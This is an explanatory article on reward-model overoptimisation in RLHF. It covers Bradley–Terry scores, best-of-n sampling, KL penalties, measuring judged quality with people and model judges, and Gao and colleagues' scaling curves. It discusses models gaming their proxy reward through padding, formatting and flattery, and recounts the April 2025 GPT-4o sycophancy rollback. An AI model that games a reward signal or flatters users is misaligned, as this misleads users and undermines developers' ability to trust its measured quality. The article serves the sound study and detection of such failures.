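# The trade-off between reward-model score and judged quality in language models

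## What the reward model scores and what the judge prefers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two, as with summaries and most conversation. People first compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a single number, its score. The developers then tune the language model so that its answers score higher.

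The score is only a prediction of what people would choose. As it rises, people like the answers more up to a point, after which the score can keep rising while people like the answers less.

The policy is the language model being tuned, viewed as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a given prompt. The reference model is the same model before tuning.

### How comparisons become a score

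In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Their dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarise and added a new final layer that outputs one number for the whole summary. They then trained the model to give the higher number to the summary the labeller chose.

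How much higher depends on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 would pick A. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 points gives 95. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Training lowers the average penalty over all comparisons.

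The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Researchers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set zero at the average score of the untuned policy. Labellers also compare only answers to the same prompt, so training does nothing to make scores comparable across prompts.

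The formula is a fairly strong assumption about people. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give an example in *Preference learning made easy*. If judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, Bradley–Terry implies that they prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778, but real judges may not. A crowd can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Some error is therefore possible before any optimisation begins.

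### Two ways to push the score up

The simpler way, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The developer draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no optimisation, and the amount of optimisation increases with n. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the expensive tiers of chat services often use related techniques.

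Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely the next time. Nothing in this loop stops the policy from wandering off towards any strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They measure the move by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

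KL = sum over all answers of policy(answer) × ln( policy(answer) / reference(answer) )

If the reference model answers a prompt "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the tuned policy says "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. The divergence is larger when a rare answer becomes common. Raising "yes" from 1% to 50% gives 1.61 nats, while raising it from 50% to 99%, the same change in percentage points, gives 0.64.

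Practitioners loosely call this quantity a distance, although swapping the two distributions changes the result (from 0.37 to 0.51 in the first example). A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so developers sample answers from the policy and average the logarithm of the two models' probability ratio.

The reward that Stiennon and colleagues optimised was accordingly

R = r(answer) − β × ln( policy(answer) / reference(answer) )

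where β sets how much the move costs. Averaged over the policy's answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence. They gave two reasons for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in their experiments: multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.5, each extra point of score makes an answer about 7.4 times likelier relative to the others. Halve β and the factor is 55.

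Best-of-n also changes the output distribution, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. Its KL divergence is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly with n, and Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 nats at n = 60,000.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They assume five possible answers to the question "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" The last column gives the share of judges who prefer each one to the same cookbook answer.

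| Answer | Chance under the reference model | Score | Judges who prefer it to the cookbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Twenty minutes." | 20% | −1.0 | 10% |
| B. "Six minutes." | 35% | 0.0 | 45% |
| C. Six minutes, then cold water to stop the cooking | 30% | 1.0 | 75% |
| D. The same, with two paragraphs on altitude and egg size | 13% | 1.6 | 60% |
| E. Praise for the question, then D's advice three times over | 2% | 2.4 | 30% |

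The reward model gives E the highest score, but judges like C best. The model has correctly learned that fuller answers tend to be better, but it gives fullness too much weight.

Best-of-n sampling on this table needs only arithmetic. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judges prefer the policy's answer to the fixed opponent's.

| n | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 49% |
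| 2 | 0.86 | 59% |
| 4 | 1.26 | 63% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 53% |
| 64 | 2.18 | 38% |
| 256 | 2.40 | 30% |

The early gains come from discarding A and B, where the score and the judges agree. As the number of draws grows, E is selected more often. It has a one-in-fifty chance of appearing in a single draw but a 73% chance of appearing at least once in 64 draws, and it is selected whenever it appears. With reinforcement learning taken to its optimum, the win rate also rises and then falls, from 56% at β = 2 to 58% at β = 1 and 38% at β = 0.25. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a smaller example of the same mechanism, with three answers, where the untuned model gives the highest-reward answer 2% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with real summaries and human labellers.

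A win rate depends on the opponent. Stiennon and colleagues compared model outputs with the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger without such training. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes another natural opponent, an ordinary answer from the reference model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the only evaluations that respect both what judges prefer and how often each answer comes up are forms of win rate. Average score is equivalent to one of these forms if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, but otherwise it may not be.

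### Three quantities under one name

"Reward" and "quality" can refer to at least three things. The proxy reward is the reward-model score being optimised. Judged quality is how often, or how strongly, a judge outside the optimisation prefers the answers; the judge may be a person or another language model. Nobody directly measures the third, the quality the developer wants, which may include accuracy, honesty or the avoidance of harm (some developers use a separate cost model for harm).

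A reward model's score, a judge's preference and the developer's aim can all differ from one another. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had gained a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company thought had probably weakened the main signal that held flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI's written specification for its models discourages flattery. The case shows that judges can prefer a model that its developer does not want. It does not show whether judged quality ever began to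 fall during training, because OpenAI published no scores over that period.

The same gap appears in experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with and flatter its user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, though the sycophantic answers could impair their judgment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a test in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Yet *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that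 truthfulness is among the traits people most often name when asked what they want from AI.

Human judgments are also expensive, and tracing a curve takes many of them. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judge with a second, larger reward model, whose score they called the gold reward and treated as the truth. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and measured how the gold reward changed. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In some runs they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities to imitate inconsistent human judges, which changed about a third of the labels.

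This arrangement makes the gap between the proxy and the judge easy to measure. It does not measure the gap between the judge and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. They point to an older experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it had grasped a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would also have given the hand a high score.

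### Overoptimisation and overfitting

The turning point is the amount of optimisation at which judged quality is highest, which is n = 4 in the egg example. Overoptimisation is optimisation past that point, where a higher proxy reward goes with lower judged quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a working test for overoptimisation, which is whether the proxy goes up while an independent measure of the task goes down from one optimisation step to the next.

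Optimising an imperfect score need not lower quality. If a reward model's scores are all off by the same amount, it still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. A score can also rise for bad reasons without any change in quality. Wahi reports that changing a prompt to use vocabulary the automated judge favoured raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is reward hacking, the broader term for exploiting a flaw in a score, but it is not overoptimisation in the sense used here because quality did not decline.

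Overfitting is different from overoptimisation, though the terms are often confused; Stiennon and colleagues wrote that optimising too far "overfits". A reward model overfits when it memorises its training comparisons and then does worse on fresh comparisons of the same kind. To avoid this, developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data. Lambert distinguishes the two faults by what the diverging numbers measure. In overfitting, they measure the same task on different data, whereas in overoptimisation the policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong target. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of overoptimisation in which the proxy is a score on a finite sample. The two accounts are compatible, but Lambert's distinction is more useful for diagnosing a fault.

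In the egg example, when two different answers are drawn from the reference model, the higher-scored one also has more support among the judges in 85% of pairs. The reward model would therefore pass a test on fresh comparisons of this kind. But when the same reward model is tested on pairs from the best-of-64 policy, nearly all of them compare D with E, and it ranks those two in the wrong order every time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a reward-model generalisation gap, meaning the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers. A good result on the reference model's answers is therefore weak evidence of how the reward model will do on the optimised policy's answers.

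The full table shows that n = 4 is the right choice. But while reward-model scores cost a developer almost nothing, every win rate requires paying judges, who may themselves reward the wrong thing. Aouad and colleagues ask how much KL divergence a developer should allow, given the amount of comparison data behind the reward model. The more general question is how much optimisation is worth applying, and how a developer would know.

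## Choosing how quality will be judged

To find the turning point, a developer needs a measure of quality that can fall while the proxy reward rises. Four are in use: human comparisons of the answers, scores from a gold reward model, scores from a second reward model trained on comparisons withheld from the first, and judgements by another language model. Price and bias matter in choosing among them, but independence from the optimised score matters more, because a judge that misses the same flaws as the reward model will keep rating answers highly after they have got worse.

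| Yardstick | Cost per judgment | Known biases | Independence from the optimised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | About a dollar | Longer answers, flattery, unchecked facts | High, unless similar ratings also feed the reward |
| Gold reward model | Close to nothing | Those of its own training data | Exposes the proxy's errors but none of its own |
| Held-out reward model | Close to nothing, but it uses up comparisons | Those of the labellers and the underlying language model | Partial |
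| Model judge | About 0.1 to 1.5 cents | Formatting, often length, sometimes its own writing | Depends on how closely it is related to the reward model |

### Human comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the trade-off with people as judges. They tuned a series of policies against one reward model, varying β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimisation made labellers prefer the policies' summaries more often. With further optimisation, preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually labellers liked the higher-scoring policies less. One policy in the series had moved 250 nats from the reference model, whereas the two policies behind the paper's main results stopped at 14 and 18. The series used an earlier reward model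 trained on less data, so its turning point is weak evidence of where another reward model's would lie.

On one set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labellers agreed on 72% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. To reach this level of agreement, the team trained its labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. It did so because an earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought fairly poor. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took a lighter approach. They picked crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing, and their researchers agreed with those workers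 only about 63% of the time.

Disagreement on this scale is less damaging than it looks if it is random. Two judges who each depart from the majority view on a random sixth of comparisons would agree with each other 72% of the time (5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6). Their errors pull every win rate towards 50%, so a 60% win rate by the majority view becomes about 57%. This flattens the curve but doesn't move its peak. Errors that grow with optimisation are worse because they do move the peak.

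Length is a likely source of such an error. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. A policy that pads its summaries will therefore gain more from the reward model than from human judges, who can catch the padding.

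Human judgments can be biased too. The tuned policies wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users did, and when Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, their larger model's win rate dropped by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Crowdworkers also rarely check facts. Bai and colleagues told theirs that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

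Judges' standards can also drift over a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the untuned model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Because the summaries always came from the same two sources, a change in the win rate would have meant that the labellers had changed. The win rate stayed roughly constant.

### How many comparisons a fall takes

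A measured win rate also carries sampling error. If the true rate is p and the developer collects n independent comparisons, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a win rate of 55% on 400 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 50.1% to 59.9%, so 400 comparisons are only just enough to tell 55% from an even split.

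Overoptimisation is a difference between two policies, and both win rates carry error. Suppose the rate falls from 55% to 53%, with 400 separate comparisons behind each figure. The standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, which is larger than the fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.02²

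or about 9,700 comparisons for each policy. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The size of the fall enters as a square, so halving it quadruples the work.

| Fall from a 55% win rate | Comparisons needed for each policy |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 2 points | 9,700 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |

A small study can detect a collapse like the one Stiennon and colleagues saw, but it can't precisely locate where judged quality starts to fall. The quality curve is almost flat near its peak, and neighbouring policies there differ by a point or two at most.

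The formula assumes independent comparisons. A developer usually learns less from ten labels on each of 40 prompts than from one label on each of 400, because labels on the same prompt tend to agree. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, though they found that taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

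Having both policies answer the same prompts reduces the number of comparisons needed, because the effect of an unusually easy or hard prompt partly cancels out of the difference between their win rates. Comparing the two policies directly reduces the number further. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, policies that win 55% and 53% against a common opponent should split 52 to 48 against each other. Detecting that split takes about 4,850 comparisons in all, against 19,500 for measuring the two win rates separately. But a direct comparison gives only the difference between those two policies, so tracing a whole curve takes a chain of them.

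*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human grading takes 2 to 3 minutes per judgment at $25 an hour, or about $0.80 to $1.25 each. At that rate, the 19,500 comparisons would cost between $16,000 and $24,000. The cost could be higher, because reading two answers probably takes longer than grading one.

### A second reward model

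A gold reward model avoids this expense because it can score as many answers as the computing budget allows, which nearly eliminates sampling error. But its scores count as the truth only within an experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. A developer working with real preferences has no such model, and if one existed, it would make sense to optimise it directly.

However, a developer can hold back some of the human comparisons and train a second reward model on them. Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They tuned policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one model and scored them with the other. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of answers before comparing the scores.

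The two scores agreed closely early in training. In the run the paper describes in most detail, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, and from then on the training model scored the policy higher than the held-out test model did. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. Larger test models also distinguished good policies from bad ones more clearly, which is a reason to make the held-out model as large as is practical.

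The split leaves each model with half the data to learn from. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so the loss of accuracy from halving is probably modest.

Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive because both preference models may fail in the same way. Think of each score as a sum:

training model's score = quality + shared error + its own error

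test model's score = quality + shared error + its own error

The shared error comes from what the two models have in common, including the labellers, the type of answer in the data and the language model from which both started. If crowdworkers in both halves of the data rewarded broken links, both models learned to score them highly. Optimisation raises every part of the training model's score, including the shared error. There is no particular reason for it to raise the test model's own error, because the policy never trained against that model.

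Suppose, as an invented example, that between two snapshots quality falls by 0.5, the shared error grows by 1.0 and the training model's own error grows by 0.3. The training score then rises by 0.8 and the test score by 0.5. The 0.3 gap between them comes from the growth in the training model's own error. Both scores rise even though quality falls, so two rising scores are poor evidence that quality has improved. A widening gap is good evidence that the policy is exploiting quirks of its reward model, but it doesn't establish on its own that quality has fallen, since the test score can rise more slowly than the training score even when quality has improved.

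Using different labellers or a different base model for the held-out half should reduce the shared error, but confirming that requires human judgments. Bai and colleagues describe the rigorous method as saving snapshots of the policy during training and having people compare them. Their crowdworkers held a conversation with two snapshots at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, on which one point of preference-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

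The snapshots improved considerably over training, but by less than the preference model predicted. Part of the shortfall arose because the preference model and the crowdworkers judged different material, not because of overoptimisation. The preference model had scored single replies at the end of conversations written by other models, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the snapshots from the first turn. When the researchers ran the preference model on the crowdworkers' actual conversations, much of the discrepancy disappeared. The rest was a real difference between the model's preferences and the crowdworkers'. A graph comparing score with judged quality should therefore use the same prompts and answers for both, or part of the gap will come from the difference in material.

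### Model judges

Asking a language model to compare the answers is far cheaper than asking people. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to grade 2,000 answers each, a job they estimated would cost $5,000 to $7,500 with three human graders per answer. A single verdict cost between about $0.001 and $0.015 in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the best-documented recent comparison of judges. At those prices, the 19,500 comparisons in the earlier example would cost about $20 to $290.

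Soumik ran five judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preference labels. With a plain prompt, their agreement with the human labels ranged from 58% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 66% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The best arrangement reached 71% by having Gemini 2.5 Flash grade five criteria and reason step by step, then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Soumik counted a tie as a third possible verdict, which makes matching harder, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 72–77% for Stiennon and colleagues' labellers. Yang and colleagues cite much higher agreement from the MT-Bench paper: 80–85% between GPT-4 and people, and 81–82% between two people. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025 and developers have since replaced them with stronger models, so the exact percentages will not last.

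The biases vary more than the agreement rates. To measure them, Soumik built pairs in which neither answer was better and subtracted the share of verdicts for one side from the share for the other. Zero means no bias, and 1 means the judge always picks the same side.

| Judge | Preference for markdown formatting over plain prose | Preference for a padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
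| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The padded answers were nearly three times as long as the originals but added no new facts. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges preferred it at least 88% of the time, so even those that favour padding can identify a more complete answer.

To check whether markdown, with its headings and bullet points, simply reads better, Soumik showed 30 of the formatting pairs to two people, who chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With only 30 pairs, each share has a standard error of about 9 points, so the judge at 97% clearly chooses markdown more often than people do, while the one at 73% may not.

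*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also finds that judges differ in how much they favour longer answers, with one of four showing no bias towards length. It warns that choosing a judge by its agreement with people can hide these differences. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people least of the five judges in the table above, but it was also the least inclined to reward padding. It might well have been the better choice for tracing overoptimisation against a reward model that favours length.

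How often a measure agrees with people also depends on the answers used to test it. ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, agreed with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models without feedback training. On summaries from the tuned models, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Soumik found something similar with judging methods. Running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflicted tended to help on ordinary chatbot answers. On LLMBar, a set of pairs where the worse answer has superficial appeal, the same method lowered every judge's accuracy, by 11 points for GPT-4o, because it discarded correct verdicts. Overoptimised answers are likely to resemble the LLMBar pairs more than ordinary chatbot answers, so a developer should validate a judge on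 the optimised policy's output.

A judge may also favour its own writing. This bias is hard to separate from merit, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Yang and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers that two other models had graded nearly equally. They counted how often a model picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it picked a designated answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. These results depend on the two grading models being right that the paired answers were about equally good. Human experts agreed with them on about 80% of a deliberately difficult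 selection.

A judge's self-preference should do limited harm when the policy competes with its own reference model, because both answers have the same origin. It matters more when the opponent is another developer's model. Shared errors are a worse problem, and they will occur if the judge also supplied the preference labels for the reward model, just as they could between Bai and colleagues' preference models. Any judge can be gamed once a developer uses its verdicts to select policies.

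Collecting more verdicts will not remove a judge's biases. With 9,700 comparisons per policy, the standard error of a win rate is about half a percentage point, but a judge that favours bullet points could shift the result by several points if optimisation makes bullet points more common. It is reasonable to use a model judge for the whole curve and pay people to compare a few policies on it, including one near the apparent peak and one well beyond it. If their verdicts differ from the model's on whether quality rose or fell between those two policies, the turning point found with the model judge is unreliable.

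### Length-controlled win rates

Some biases can be estimated and subtracted. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judge compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. They asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. To estimate it, they fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

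P(model wins) = logistic( model term + length term + instruction term )

The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term measures how good the model is relative to the opponent. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off as that difference grows. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

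Suppose on a typical instruction the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The raw probability of winning is logistic(0.8), or 69%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(0.2), or 55%, so most of the model's lead came from writing longer answers.

The correction made win rates much less sensitive to instructions about length. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that another model's controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% as its length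 instructions changed.

Length control cannot separate a judge's irrational preference for length from cases where the longer answer is better because it contains more, so it removes some of both. It is most useful for studying overoptimisation when reported alongside the raw win rate. If the raw rate keeps climbing while the length-controlled rate falls, the policy is probably gaining by writing more, and the developer has to find out whether users want the extra text. Judges' preferences for formatting and flattery need separate corrections.

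### When people prefer the wrong answer

Even a precise measurement of human preference can mislead, as it did before the release of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users liked the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new model and compares the results with those for the existing one. OpenAI says its offline evaluations, run on prepared datasets, generally looked good too. The company went with these results despite its expert testers' doubts, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

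The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it tracked, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the training reward had used the same kind of clicks. Although the test clicks were new, if people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, they do so in both the training and test data. A held-out reward model has a similar problem, since it can share errors with the reward model used in training.

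In both accounts, OpenAI gave user metrics more weight than its experts' views, but they differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had called this version too sycophantic, but that it won the A/B tests because users came back more often.

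A thumbs-up also records a reaction to one answer at one moment. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), conceded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Asking users whether they trust the model would not have helped much, because participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* trusted the sycophantic model more, in both its competence and its integrity.

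After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Developers can also ask judges narrower questions than which answer they prefer. Besides asking for an overall preference, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage and coherence, with written rules for each. A summary that contained anything absent from the original post could score no more than 5 for accuracy. Such rules cover only the faults that their writers thought to include, and before April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

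## Measuring how score and quality change with optimisation

After choosing a judge, the developer can plot proxy reward and judged quality as two curves against the amount of optimisation the policy has had. The turning point is where the quality curve peaks.

### Tracing the two curves

The developer first chooses a set of prompts and a reference model, and uses them for every point on the curves. The prompts should not have been used to train either the reward model or the policy.

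For best-of-n, one round of sampling is enough to measure many values of n. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, drew 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used that pool to calculate the result for every n up to 256. They sorted the answers to each prompt by proxy score and worked out how often each would have the highest score among n answers picked at random. A pool of four answers, for example, contains six possible pairs. The top-scoring answer wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. The expected gold reward at n = 2 is therefore (3 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third) / 6, where first, second and third are the gold rewards of those answers.

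This gives a much smoother curve than drawing a new set of answers for each n, but the smoothness can be misleading. At n = 256, only the top answer in each pool counts, so the estimate is noisiest at the right-hand end, where a fall would appear. Neighbouring points also share most of their answers, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

In reinforcement learning, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the policy at intervals during training) and has each one answer the fixed prompts. Wang and colleagues did this every 10 steps in 600-step runs. Runs that differ only in their random seed reach a given KL divergence at different steps, so averaging them step by step would blur the curve. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, instead grouped the checkpoints from all seeds into bands of KL divergence and plotted the mean and standard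 deviation of the gold reward in each band.

The scores then need a common zero and a common scale. Gao and colleagues set zero at the untuned policy's average and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought its implied preference probabilities closest to the gold model's. Without a common scale, the gap between the curves means little, because a proxy whose scores happen to be twice as large would seem to overshoot. Rescaling doesn't affect where the gold curve peaks. To put a win rate against the reference model on the same plot, a developer can reverse the Bradley–Terry formula. A win rate of p becomes a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes about 1.

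Finally, the developer fits a formula to the quality curve and tests it on policies optimised further than any used in the fit. A formula with two adjustable parameters can fit most smooth curves that rise and then fall, so a close fit within the measured range is only weak evidence that the formula will hold outside it.

### The distance for best-of-n

The horizontal axis is usually KL divergence or its square root. For best-of-n, developers normally take the limit given in the first section as the distance itself:

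KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score below it. The reference model's answers are spread evenly over these ranks, so their probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of the two densities. The KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm over best-of-n answers, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u over these answers is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

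The result doesn't depend on the reward model, the prompt or the language model. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) point out in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* that it does assume no two answers tie. Ties make the true divergence smaller than the formula gives, so *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) presents the formula as an upper bound. The egg example has many ties because there are only five possible answers. At n = 256 the formula gives 4.5 nats, but the true divergence is 3.9. The true divergence can never exceed ln 50, or 3.91 nats, which is its value when selection always returns an answer that the reference model gives 2% of the time. Long answers rarely tie, so the formula is nearly exact for them.

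### Gao and colleagues' curves

Gao and colleagues traced these curves using their gold model instead of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of these and kept the other 10,000 for validation. The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. They optimised it with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and left out the KL penalty in their main PPO runs.

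The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL, two formulas described the gold reward R, measured as a gain over the untuned policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gains and β how quickly they erode. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which removes the problem, but that version was substantially worse at predicting points outside the fitted range.

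The researchers' strongest evidence is that their best-of-n formula accurately predicted results they had not yet collected. They chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Fits to the early part of each run predicted the later part, but the researchers had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

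The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look quite different. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

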